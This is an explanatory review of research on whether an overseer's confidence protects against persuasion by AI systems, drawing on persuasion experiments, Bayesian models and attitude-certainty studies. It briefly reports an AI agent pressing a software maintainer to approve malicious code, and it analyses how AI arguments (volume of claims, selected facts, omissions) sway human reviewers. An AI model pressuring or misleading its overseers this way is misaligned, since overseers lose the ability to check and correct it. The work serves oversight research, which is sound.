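# Does human confidence protect overseers against persuasion by capable AI systems?

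## What it would mean for confidence to protect an overseer

Human oversight of AI means having people check, rate or approve what AI systems say and do. For example, programmers review code that an AI agent wrote, doctors check a suggested diagnosis before acting on it, and paid raters compare chatbot answers so that developers can train the next model on the raters' judgments. A person who does this is called an overseer, or usually a judge in experiments. The overseer is supposed to correct the system, but the system can also persuade the overseer, because a modern system can argue for its answer, reply to objections and continue for as long as the person will listen. One might hope that an overseer who is confident in a judgment will be harder to talk out of it.

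In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues asked people whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when a person floating in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it into the pool. The level goes down. While the rock is in the canoe, it makes the boat push aside water equal to the rock's weight. On the bottom of the pool, the rock pushes aside only its own volume of water, which weighs less because rock is denser than water. In a trial run with 90 students, 19% got this right.

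Suppose a reviewer among that 19% faces a chatbot instructed to argue for "up". The chatbot can point out that a sunken rock displaces water, just as a person getting into a bath makes the water rise. This is true, but it leaves out that the canoe floats higher once the rock is gone. The reviewer has to notice the omission on her own while fluent replies keep arriving. Participants in the experiments had up to five minutes of this sort of conversation before they answered again.

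AI systems also try to persuade people outside psychology experiments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. Its *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes an AI agent that pressed the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, but we can't tell from one refusal whether they felt certain, knew the code well or were just careful with strangers.

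Persuasion here means changing what somebody thinks by communicating with them, whether honestly or not. Writers on AI risk often distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as honest argument and manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, and it lists evading oversight among the things manipulation could help AI systems do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) says that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny. The distinction matters a good deal for judging the system but less for judging the overseer, since an honestly mistaken system can also argue her out of a right answer, and she may not know whether the system is mistaken or manipulative. When the adviser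 in one of the canoe experiments was instructed to keep arguing for wrong answers, participants rated "it made errors" and "someone told it to mislead me" as about equally likely.

### Confidence, certainty and calibration

Confidence is how likely a person thinks it is that their own answer is right, usually given from 0 to 100%. On a question with two options, a person with no idea should report 50%. Several experiments instead use a slider on which 0 means having no idea, so 40% on that slider indicates a weak preference for the chosen answer rather than a belief that it is probably wrong.

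Opinions about taxes or immigration can't be scored as right or wrong, so psychologists who study them measure attitude certainty, which is how convinced a person is of an opinion. This differs from how extreme the opinion is, since a voter can be quite convinced that a lukewarm view of a tax is the right one. Results on attitude certainty apply to overseers only by analogy, because nobody can say whether a change in such an opinion was a mistake.

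Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. For a well-calibrated person, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The Brier score combines calibration and accuracy in one number. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the answers, where *p* is the confidence in an answer, written as a probability, and *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose a reviewer gives ten answers, all at 90%. If nine are right, nine of the terms equal 0.01 and one equals 0.81, so the score is 0.09. If only six are right, the score is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% every time. If she had said 60% for those same ten answers, the score would have been 0.24. But good calibration doesn't require skill. Someone who says 50% to everything and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, even though their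 confidence doesn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

Overconfidence is confidence higher than a person's accuracy warrants. Jones and colleagues found that 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. They had picked puzzles that most people find hard, so the figure is a poor guide to how often confident people err in general. But an overseer would be in trouble on this sort of question, where the obvious answer seems right and is false. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 after hearing from either one AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer (a consultancy) or two arguing for opposite answers (a debate). The judges were overconfident under both arrangements, most of all when their confidence was above 80%.

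### Harmful and beneficial updates

In another of the puzzles, a large block of ice floats in a bathtub filled to the brim, and the reviewer has to say whether the tub will overflow when the ice melts. It won't, because the meltwater fills exactly the space the ice took up below the surface. Suppose the reviewer who was right about the canoe is wrong about the bathtub, and the chatbot now argues for the correct answer. If she kept her right answer in the first conversation only because she was firm, she will keep her wrong answer in this one too.

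Resistance to persuasion is therefore a poor test of an overseer. An overseer who never changes their mind rejects every false argument, but also every true one. Some common measures obscure this problem. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction", the rate at which people drop their first answer for the AI's. Taken alone, it doesn't distinguish switches that corrected a mistake from switches that replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Researchers who study human-AI decisions therefore use separate terms for the two failures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

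Two rates keep the directions apart, and Rahman and colleagues report both. The harmful update rate is the share of initially correct answers that become incorrect after the person has heard the argument. The beneficial update rate is the share of initially incorrect answers that become correct. Call them *h* and *b*, and let *a* be the share of answers that were right at the start. Then

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*b*.

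Listening improves a reviewer's accuracy only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). A reviewer who starts out right 80% of the time needs her rate of beneficial updates to be more than four times her rate of harmful ones. If *h* is 20% and *b* is 50%, her accuracy drops from 80% to 74%. With the same rates, a reviewer who starts at 50% rises to 65%. So stubbornness can be a decent policy for someone who is nearly always right, but people tend to consult a capable system on matters where they are less reliable.

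Confidence protects an overseer if it lowers *h* without lowering *b*. The protection is weaker if both rates fall but the harmful one, *h*, falls enough to justify the drop in *b*.

*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) is an example of the weaker kind. Its 121 participants read short summaries of company earnings calls, predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over three days, saw an AI prediction and then made a final choice. There were only two options, so anyone who disagreed with wrong advice was right at first. The rates at which people accepted wrong and right advice are therefore also their harmful and beneficial update rates.

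| | Confidence below the median | Confidence above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Gave up a wrong answer for right advice | 41.2% | 27.9% |

Confident decisions had half as many harmful updates as less confident ones, but only about two thirds as many beneficial ones. Per hundred disagreements of each kind, less confident people lost 43 right answers and gained 41, while more confident people had a better balance, losing 21 and gaining 28. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) similarly reports that participants whose self-confidence became less well calibrated adopted fewer of an AI's correct predictions and fewer of its incorrect ones.

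Rates from different experiments are not always comparable because they depend on what the judge heard. Rahman and colleagues count every session, including those where a lone adviser argued for the answer the judge already held. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where the advice conflicted with the judge's first answer, which measures resistance more directly.

### Knowledge, being right and having practised

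People who feel sure usually have other advantages, and any of these might be what keeps them from changing their minds. The canoe reviewer may know Archimedes' principle and so be able to work out what the chatbot left out. She may have said "down" on a hunch and happen to be right. Or she may have had this same argument with a friend last year and remember how to answer when somebody brings up the sunken rock. People can also feel sure without any of these advantages.

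The one direct check in the puzzle experiments found no sign that knowledge protects people against persuasion. Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate their own experience in physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves higher were more confident and more often correct, but they were no harder to persuade. This is limited evidence, because self-ratings are a crude measure and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the experiments tested few experts.

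Being right could help people resist persuasion even without special learning, because any argument for a false answer must contain an error, which an alert listener may find. In the same data, confidence was associated with resistance mainly among people whose first answer was correct, and much less among people whose first answer was wrong. This pattern supports that explanation, because if confident people were simply stubborn, confidence would have predicted resistance equally in both groups.

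Inoculation is based on practice. People first see a weakened attack on a belief together with its refutation, so that they can resist a stronger attack later. If inoculation works by giving people a ready reply, their confidence may be a by-product of having that reply, and raising their confidence in some other way would not protect them.

Most studies of AI advice only measure confidence, by asking people how sure they are and then seeing who yields to the advice. They therefore cannot separate the effect of confidence from the effects of knowledge, having the right answer or having practised arguments. To isolate confidence, researchers have to raise it in a randomly chosen half of the participants, for example by telling them that they did well on a practice round regardless of their score. Randomization spreads the other factors about evenly across the two halves, so a difference in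 resistance must come from the treatment. But the praise may also improve people's mood or make the task seem too easy to need advice, and either could affect their resistance.

In the share-price study, Takayanagi and colleagues treat the gaps in the table above as gains that could be achieved by changing people's confidence. They project that raising confidence would lead people to accept 51.6% less wrong advice, and that lowering it would lead them to accept 47.6% more right advice. But the table records the participants' own confidence, so the projection assumes that a hesitant person whose confidence was raised would act like someone who was already confident. Deciding when to raise or lower confidence would also require knowing in advance which advice was wrong.

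The study randomised the tone of the summary each participant saw (positive, neutral or negative) while holding the facts constant. Both the positive and negative versions left people more confident than the neutral one, so confidence can rise without any new knowledge. The study does not report whether the extra confidence changed how much advice people took, which we would need to know to judge whether it protected them.

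### How persuasive current systems are

How much protection an overseer needs depends on how persuasive the AI is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an early large study, measured AI persuasion in experiments with 76,977 British adults. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted political opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model did; for the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

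*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with people who persuade for a living or for sport. The paper, which first appeared in June 2026, covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The shifts in agreement below are relative to a control group that chatted about a neutral topic.

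| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, on issues they chose | 8.3 |
| The same debaters, returning | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool built around the AI | 9.7 |
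| AI systems (average of the first two experiments) | A prompt to lead with information | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best performers stood to win £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

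Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is somewhat reassuring for elections, but less so for oversight, where the person often approves or rejects the work soon after hearing the argument.

Opinion shifts also don't translate directly into harmful updates. The participants were not checking anyone's work, and most policy questions had no correct answer that they could be persuaded to abandon. But Jones and colleagues measured shifts on their science and logic puzzles that were well above those typical of the political experiments, even though one might expect people to be steadier on matters of fact.

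The AI's advantage seems to come largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters vanished (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). These limits changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. But across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that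 were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

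## Models of belief updating and tests of them

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence ought to change a belief, so it offers a baseline for how much protection confidence should provide. It is easiest to use with odds. A reviewer who is 80% confident in an answer puts the odds that it is right at 4 to 1, because 80% is four times 20%. Each argument against the answer has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely she would be to meet that argument if her answer were wrong than if it were right. To update, she divides:

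odds after the argument = odds before the argument / likelihood ratio.

Suppose each argument a chatbot makes against a person's answer has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it divides her odds of being right by 3. If she starts at 60% confidence, her odds are 1.5 to 1. One argument lowers them to 0.5 to 1, or 33% confidence, and she changes sides. If she starts at 95%, her odds fall from 19 to 6.3, then 2.1, then 0.7, so she changes sides at the third argument. If she starts at 99%, she changes sides at the fifth.

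In general she changes sides once the number of arguments exceeds log(odds)/log(likelihood ratio). If her odds triple, it takes one more argument to change her mind. Going from 99% to 99.9% confidence multiplies her odds by about ten but only raises the number of arguments needed from five to seven. A system that can keep producing arguments will therefore eventually overturn any confidence below 100%, even if each argument is weak. If the 37 or so checkable claims that Hackenburg and colleagues' AI made per conversation were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of just 1.2, together they would divide her odds by about 850, enough to overturn 99.8% confidence.

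This arithmetic describes a listener who takes every argument at face value. A rational listener would often give the same arguments much less weight, because they overlap or because the persuader picked them.

### Repeated and selected arguments

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each argument gives new information to someone who has heard the earlier ones. In the canoe puzzle, a chatbot arguing that the pool's level rises might point out that a sunken rock displaces water, then that a bath rises when you get in, then that a stone dropped into a full glass makes it spill. All three illustrate the same argument. A reviewer who gives each of them a ratio of 3 divides her odds by 27, when she should divide them by 3. She should assess the ratio for each new argument given everything she has already heard. That ratio is 1 for a paraphrase and between 1 and 3 for an argument that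 partly overlaps with an earlier one.

People are not good at making this correction. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes experiments on collective judgments in which repetition alone strongly swayed participants, even when the layout made the repetition as visible as possible, and sometimes even after a warning. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) argue in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* that people undervalue independent opinions that conflict with each other, but put some trust in agreement among opinions that were never independent, and so can end up more confident in their less accurate judgments. An overseer who asks three chatbots trained on much the same text may make the same mistake when all three agree.

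A reviewer should apply a different discount when a chatbot selects the facts she sees. Suppose ten facts bear on her answer. Each has a 60% chance of looking bad for the answer if it is wrong and a 20% chance if it is right. A bad-looking fact that she came across at random would have a likelihood ratio of 3, and two would have a combined ratio of 9. But a chatbot instructed to argue against her searches all ten and shows her two that look bad. It will find two 99.8% of the time if she is wrong and 62% of the time if she is right, so the correct ratio is 99.8/62, or about 1.6. If she started out 80% confident in her answer, she should drop to 71%, but she would drop to 31% if she forgot about the selection.

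She can also learn from what the chatbot leaves out. If it was free to show every bad-looking fact and showed only two, she can infer that the other eight look fine. Each of those has a ratio of 0.5 (40% divided by 80%), so the ten facts together have a ratio of 9 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.035, and she should come away more confident than before. This reasoning requires her to know roughly how many facts there are and to trust that the chatbot can't invent new ones. Neither assumption is safe with a language model. Even so, an advocate's argument counts as evidence only to the extent that it is better than what the advocate could have found for a false answer.

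Even people who know that a source deserves no weight may give it some. In the experiment in *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, participants chose between two colours after seeing which colour various sources supported. Some sources had a stated reliability of 50%, no better than a coin toss, but they still influenced the participants. When asked afterwards, participants correctly reported this influence, and that it was greater when more of the worthless sources had agreed with them. The bias did not measurably lower their accuracy in that task, perhaps because the worthless sources, unlike a determined persuader, did not all push towards the wrong answer.

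### How people weigh advice

Psychologists have mostly studied how people combine their own judgment with somebody else's by using numerical estimates. In a judge-adviser experiment, the judge makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the shift the judge made, divided by the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

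A judge who ignores the advice gives it a weight of 0, and one who adopts it completely gives it a weight of 1. In a sample question from *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), the judge estimates when the Suez Canal opened. She guesses 1905 and the adviser guesses 1830. If she then settles on 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years between the guesses, so the weight is 0.27. If she had averaged the two guesses, she would have been within two years of the correct date, 1869.

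In Yaniv's first study, 30 students dated 15 historical events and earned a bonus for accuracy. They gave an average weight of 0.27 to advice from other students who were about as accurate as they were. The best weight would have averaged 0.44, so they underused good advice. The advice still reduced their average error from 56 years to 45, and adding the missing 0.17 to every weight would have reduced the remaining error by only 3% to 6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

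Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, gave people low, medium or high levels of training on a prediction task before offering them advice. According to Yaniv, participants moved about 20% to 30% of the way towards the advice. They took more advice from people with more experience than themselves, but experienced participants still took some from novices. Harvey and Fischer attributed this to a reluctance to reject help outright. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, apparently to share responsibility for a possible error. This is a little worrying for oversight, because one might expect an experienced reviewer to be firmest when the stakes are high.

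A low average weight on advice can also make people seem more consistently cautious than they are. Soll and Larrick (2009) observed that people revising an estimate tend either to average their own number with the adviser's or to choose one of the two. In Yaniv's first study, 58% of the weights were 0.3 or lower, but 22% were 0.7 or higher, so in about a fifth of cases the judge mostly adopted the adviser's estimate. When an overseer has to approve or reject something, these large shifts matter most.

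Soll and Larrick mathematically compared averaging two people's estimates with choosing one of them, and found that averaging was usually more effective. Choosing works well when one person is much more accurate than the other and the judge can tell which. A judge who keeps her own estimate because she feels sure of it is therefore using her confidence to judge which estimate is better.

None of these studies raised or lowered confidence directly. Harvey and Fischer varied training, and Yaniv split his judges into a more knowledgeable and a less knowledgeable half by the accuracy of their first estimates. In Yaniv's first study, the more knowledgeable half gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less knowledgeable half 0.33. This is sensible, since people who know more have less to learn from a randomly chosen student. In his second study, the more knowledgeable judges gave less weight to advice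 that was further from their own estimate, going from 0.33 for nearby advice to 0.17 for distant advice, while the weights of the less knowledgeable judges stayed between 0.44 and 0.53.

Yaniv's third study comes closest to separating harmful from beneficial updates. A computer generated the advice by raising or lowering 76 judges' own estimates by 15 to 75 years, so that half of the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. The weights below are averages over near, intermediate and distant advice.

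| | Advice pointing towards the truth | Advice pointing away from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable judges | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Less knowledgeable judges | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Both groups gave somewhat more weight to the helpful advice, presumably because they could recall something that supported it. Knowledge reduced the weight of misleading advice by 0.09 and of helpful advice by 0.06, but the difference between these reductions was not significant. The knowledgeable judges seem to have given less weight to advice in general.

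Yaniv attributes the low weights to judges knowing the reasons for their own estimates but not the adviser's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each estimate again next to somebody else's. On one or two questions, the experimenters secretly changed the labels, so that the participant's real estimate appeared as the stranger's advice and a different number appeared as the participant's own. In the first experiment, 76 of 99 people didn't notice. If people were relying on the reasons behind their original estimate, they should have moved strongly towards the "advice". In all four experiments, they instead favoured the number they believed was theirs. People's apparent confidence in their own judgment may therefore be partly a preference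 for whatever they believe is theirs, even when they have no knowledge to support it.

Trouche and colleagues think that giving advice little weight is a reasonable default, because other people's interests rarely match ours exactly. They add that people give it more weight when the adviser seems competent and honest or offers good arguments. In most of these experiments, the advice was only a number from a stranger. A chatbot sounds competent and can argue for whatever it advises, so the low weights probably overstate how well people would resist one.

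### When confidence changes how evidence counts

In Bayes' rule, confidence determines a person's starting belief but shouldn't affect how much a new piece of evidence moves them. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) ran three studies, with 28, 23 and 25 participants, to test whether it does. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for about a third of a second, judged whether it was drifting left or right, and rated their confidence. They then saw a second cloud, which always drifted in the same direction as the first, and answered again. This gave anyone who had made a mistake a chance to correct it.

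To raise confidence without raising accuracy, the experimenters increased the share of dots moving in the wrong direction from 5% to 15%, and increased the share moving in the right direction enough to keep the task equally hard. People were right just as often, but their confidence rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first study. Those whose confidence rose more also tended to show a larger drop in changes of mind (a correlation of −0.69). A correlation across a small group of people is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a difference between the two conditions would have been, but the same correlation appeared in all three studies.

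Under Bayes' rule, a confident person needs more evidence to change their mind, so reluctance to do so isn't necessarily a bias. Rollwage and colleagues distinguished bias from Bayesian updating with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence that moves towards one of two boundaries and produces an answer when it reaches one. Confidence could start the total closer to the boundary for the original answer, as high prior odds would. It could also change how fast new evidence moves the total, which would distort the likelihood ratio. The researchers fitted ten versions of the model to the answers and response times in the second study. The best version included both effects, and the effect on speed was larger. Confident participants took in evidence for their first answer faster and evidence against it more slowly.

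In the third study, the researchers recorded magnetic fields from participants' brains. They trained a classifier to tell from the signals during the first cloud whether the person was about to answer left or right, then applied it to the signals during the second cloud to track how evidence accumulated. After a low-confidence answer, evidence accumulated whether or not it agreed with the answer. After a high-confidence answer, contrary evidence barely accumulated. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* attributes a similar bias to how the brain reads out evidence it has already encoded. If something like this happens with arguments, an overseer could fully take in an objection and still give it no weight.

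That condition is doubtful, because judging dots takes a second or so and involves no persuader. The second cloud was also always accurate, so a bias against contrary evidence could only do harm in this task. Rollwage and colleagues note that the bias might be useful where new information is misleading.

Rollwage and Fleming (2021), in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, used simulations to test when confirmation bias helps. Their simulated decision-makers received two noisy pieces of evidence about a question with two possible answers. Unbiased decision-makers added the log odds, which is equivalent to the multiplication and division above. Biased ones multiplied the second piece's contribution by 1 + *c* if it supported their initial answer and by 1 − *c* if it didn't, with *c* between 0 and 1. At high levels of *c*, accuracy fell from 85% to about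 77%. The loss was largest when the first piece of evidence was weak and the second was strong, which is roughly the situation of a reviewer who has a hunch and hears from a well-informed, honest system.

To match the dots experiments, Rollwage and Fleming then made the bias depend on confidence. They multiplied *c* by 2(*p* − 0.5), where *p* is the confidence in the first answer, so somebody at 50% has no bias and somebody at 100% has the full bias. The table applies this formula, with *c* = 1, to the chatbot's arguments with a likelihood ratio of 3. The calculation extends the model beyond the two pieces of evidence in the simulations and assumes the bias stays at its starting level throughout the conversation.

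| Starting confidence | Arguments needed, unbiased | Arguments needed, biased |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 2 | 4 |
| 95% | 3 | 27 |
| 99% | 5 | 210 |

With this bias, confidence is no longer easy to wear down. A reviewer who is 99% confident would be practically immune to persuasion by any chatbot, including one trying to correct her, so the value of that immunity depends heavily on how often she is wrong when she feels that sure.

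Rollwage and Fleming also varied metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well it should, given the evidence behind the answers. When efficiency was below 1, decision-makers with the confidence-dependent bias did worse than unbiased ones. At 1, the two groups did not differ significantly in a test with evidence of moderate strength. Above 1, the biased group did better by about 2 to 3 percentage points. Efficiency can exceed 1 only if confidence draws on something the original answer didn't use, such as a second look that makes a person suspect a mistake. This is a demanding condition, although Rollwage and Fleming cite evidence that people often meet it in simple tasks. Their simulated evidence was noisy but not chosen to mislead, so the benefit against a deliberate persuader could be larger.

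Good calibration alone doesn't protect reviewers against persuasion. Suppose three reviewers each answer the same 100 questions and get 81 right. A chatbot then makes two independent arguments against every answer, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Together the arguments divide the odds that an answer is right by 9, so an unbiased reviewer changes any answer held with less than 90% confidence.

Anna is 95% confident in 60 of her answers, of which 57 are right, and 60% confident in the other 40, of which 24 are right. She gives up 24 of her 81 right answers (30%) and 16 of her 19 wrong ones (84%). Ben is 95% confident in every answer, which makes him overconfident, and he gives up none. Carla is 81% confident in every answer. She is perfectly calibrated and gives up all 100. Which overseer a developer should prefer depends on how often the chatbot is right, but only Anna's confidence makes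 her resist false arguments more often than correct ones.

There is some evidence that some people are confident when they are wrong and resist correction. Rollwage and Fleming describe their earlier work, in which dogmatic participants were unusually overconfident after making errors in a perceptual task, and people whose confidence tracked their accuracy poorly made less use of corrective evidence. The puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues are more encouraging, because confidence went with resistance to persuasion mainly among people who were right.

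The models therefore predict that confidence will protect selectively when it is well calibrated and varies with accuracy from one answer to the next. In that case, harmful updates should decline faster than beneficial ones as confidence rises. When confidence is high regardless of accuracy, both should decline together, and a person's wrong answers should become as hard to change as their right ones.

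## Experiments that measure or alter attitude certainty

Most of the evidence behind these models comes from people estimating dates or watching dots. Social psychologists have studied a more familiar situation for decades, in which a person with an opinion receives an argument against it. They call the opinion an attitude, meaning a general evaluation of something as good or bad. An attitude is strong if it lasts, resists persuasion and affects what the person thinks and does. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, treat certainty as a predictor of strength rather than a form of it. Other predictors include how extreme the attitude is, how quickly it comes to mind and how much the person knows about the subject.

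These predictors correlate only modestly with each other, and each sometimes fails. In McGuire's work on undefended beliefs, people who agreed strongly that it is good to brush one's teeth every day were easy to talk out of it, because they had no practice in defending the idea. Litt and Tormala (2010) similarly found that making a difficult choice between two options left people keener on the one they picked, but that this enthusiasm often gave way after slight negative feedback. Paid raters who have to choose between two similar chatbot answers may form preferences that are fragile in the same way.

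### Reported certainty and other signs of strength

Bassili (1996) compared two ways of measuring attitude strength. One is to ask people about their own attitudes, for example how certain they are, and the other is to observe the attitude in use, for example by timing how quickly a person reports it. Bassili asked people for their views on employment quotas, pornography laws and hate speech, then raised possible points against those views and asked whether these would make them feel differently. People with more extreme views were less likely to say they would, as were people who reported their views faster. Bassili argued that measures like these predict resistance better than people's own judgments about their attitudes do. But *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on certainty, cites Bassili's finding that people who felt more certain were more likely to give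 a similar answer ten or more days later.

A more recent review, *Attitude Strength* (2023), recommends measuring each property of an attitude in both ways. But certainty, a feeling about one's own opinion, has no objective measure. Knowledge can be measured both ways, and according to Tormala and Rucker, what people know about a topic often correlates weakly with how much they think they know. People feel more knowledgeable when they have internet access or when their friends know about the topic. In an experiment by Tormala and Petty (2007), all participants read three arguments for a new department store. Those who had first read one argument about a different store felt they knew more about the new store than those who had first read six.

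People who know a lot about a topic and people who think they do both tend to resist persuasion, but those who think they know a lot are also less interested in new information. People who actually know a lot process information more objectively, unless the topic arouses strong feelings, in which case their knowledge makes them more biased. This is fairly encouraging for the review of code or lab results, which seldom arouses feelings as strong as those about abortion.

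*Consumer Conviction and Commitment* suggests three reasons why certainty might make somebody harder to persuade. People who feel sure may require more evidence before they change their minds, may look more aggressively for faults in an opposing argument, or may decide that they need no more information and stop paying attention. Requiring more evidence and paying less attention would both protect an overseer's wrong answers along with her right ones. Looking for faults is more promising, because any argument against a right answer must contain a fault, but people determined to find faults also see them in sound arguments.

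### Changing how certain people feel

Unlike most studies of AI advice, many experiments on attitudes randomly alter people's certainty while leaving their opinions unchanged, so they can show that certainty causes resistance. But the opinions usually concern topics such as campus policies, shops and political issues. Participants, many of them students, typically read one or two short messages that they believe come from other people. Because the questions have no correct answer, the experiments can't show whether certainty reduces harmful changes of mind more than beneficial ones.

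Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007) showed that certainty has two parts. Clarity is the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and correctness is the sense that the attitude is right. Someone may be clear that they dislike a painting without believing that everyone else should dislike it. In one experiment, undergraduates gave their opinion of a new university policy and were then told, regardless of their answers, that either most or very few of the other students surveyed agreed with them. Students who were told that most others agreed became more certain, particularly that their opinion was correct. Expressing an opinion repeatedly mostly increases clarity.

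The table lists this and other treatments that Tormala and Rucker describe.

| What the researchers did | Who felt more certain |
|---|---|
| Told students that most, or very few, other students shared their view | Those who heard that most did |
| Had people report an attitude six times, or once | Those who reported it six times |
| Asked people for three, or seven, arguments for their own view of doctor-assisted suicide | Those who gave three, if their views were moderate |
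| Told people that they had listed more, or fewer, thoughts on an issue than most | Those who heard that they had listed more |
| Had people play the role of a boss, or of an employee | The bosses |

None of these treatments gave people any information about the issue except the news that others agreed, which would have been relevant if true. People who produced seven arguments for their view ended up less sure of it than people who produced fewer, apparently because the last few were hard to think of. Requiring overseers to write a long justification for each decision could likewise make them less sure of decisions they had got right.

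Researchers ask overseers to report how confident they are that their judgments are correct. A reviewer who restates her verdict every time a chatbot objects will probably become clearer about what she thinks, and she could easily mistake that clarity for a better reason to think it.

### Certainty gained or lost by resisting

Resisting an argument can make people more certain of their original opinion. Tormala and Petty (2002) told participants to argue against a message that opposed their view. Some believed the message's arguments were strong and others believed they were weak, although everyone read the same text. Both groups kept their original opinions, but only those who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain than a control group that had read no message. Resisting a supposed expert also increased certainty, and the added certainty helped people resist later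 attempts to persuade them.

This reaction is partly reasonable. If a capable critic looks for flaws in an answer and finds only objections that the reviewer can rebut, the answer is more likely to be right, much as an advocate's silence about eight out of ten facts was evidence in the earlier example. But this depends on the critic having actually made a strong case, and in the experiment the label alone was enough to raise certainty. Because AI systems have a reputation for being capable, an overseer who has just rejected a poor argument from one may become more certain than she should, whether her answer is right or wrong.

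Tormala, Clarkson and Petty (2006) found the opposite effect in people who resisted a message but felt they had done it badly. Their opinions stayed the same, but they were less certain of them afterwards. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* gives the example of a customer who turns a salesperson down but thinks, "I almost gave in". Tormala and Rucker report that this loss of certainty makes people easier to persuade later. This matters in a conversation with a chatbot, where the next attempt comes a few seconds later. An experiment that only recorded final answers would count such people as having resisted successfully.

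People's reasons for resisting a message can also affect their certainty. In a 2007 study by Tormala and colleagues, university students read a message supporting a campus policy and were told that its author belonged to a small minority of students who favoured it. Most rejected the message, but they became less certain of their own view only if they thought they had rejected it because of who wrote it and considered that reason illegitimate. A reviewer who dismisses an objection merely because a machine produced it might also become less certain, although the study didn't involve machines.

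People who try to resist persuasion and fail can end up especially sure of their new opinion. Rucker and Petty (2004) showed participants an advertisement that was hard to refute. Those who had searched it for weaknesses were no less persuaded than the others, and they were more certain of their new attitude. They seem to have reasoned that the advertisement must be right because they had looked for faults and found none.

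The strength of that reasoning depends on how likely a person is to find a fault if there is one. Suppose a reviewer never sees faults in sound arguments but would notice the fault in 80% of unsound ones. If she finds nothing, the odds that the argument is sound go up by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5. If she would notice the fault in only 10% of unsound arguments, the odds go up by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.1, so finding nothing is almost no evidence that the argument is sound. The fault in the chatbot's argument in the canoe puzzle is hard to notice because it is an omission, and everything the argument does say is true. An overseer advised to "think critically" about such an argument could end up more confident in the wrong answer than if she had accepted the argument casually.

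### When certainty makes people easier to persuade

In most of this research, raising certainty makes attitudes more durable. Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker challenged that view in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008), proposing that certainty amplifies an attitude's existing tendencies. Clearly positive or negative attitudes tend to resist persuasion, so certainty should make them more resistant. Ambivalent attitudes, which combine positive and negative reactions to the same thing, tend to be susceptible to persuasion, so certainty should make them more susceptible.

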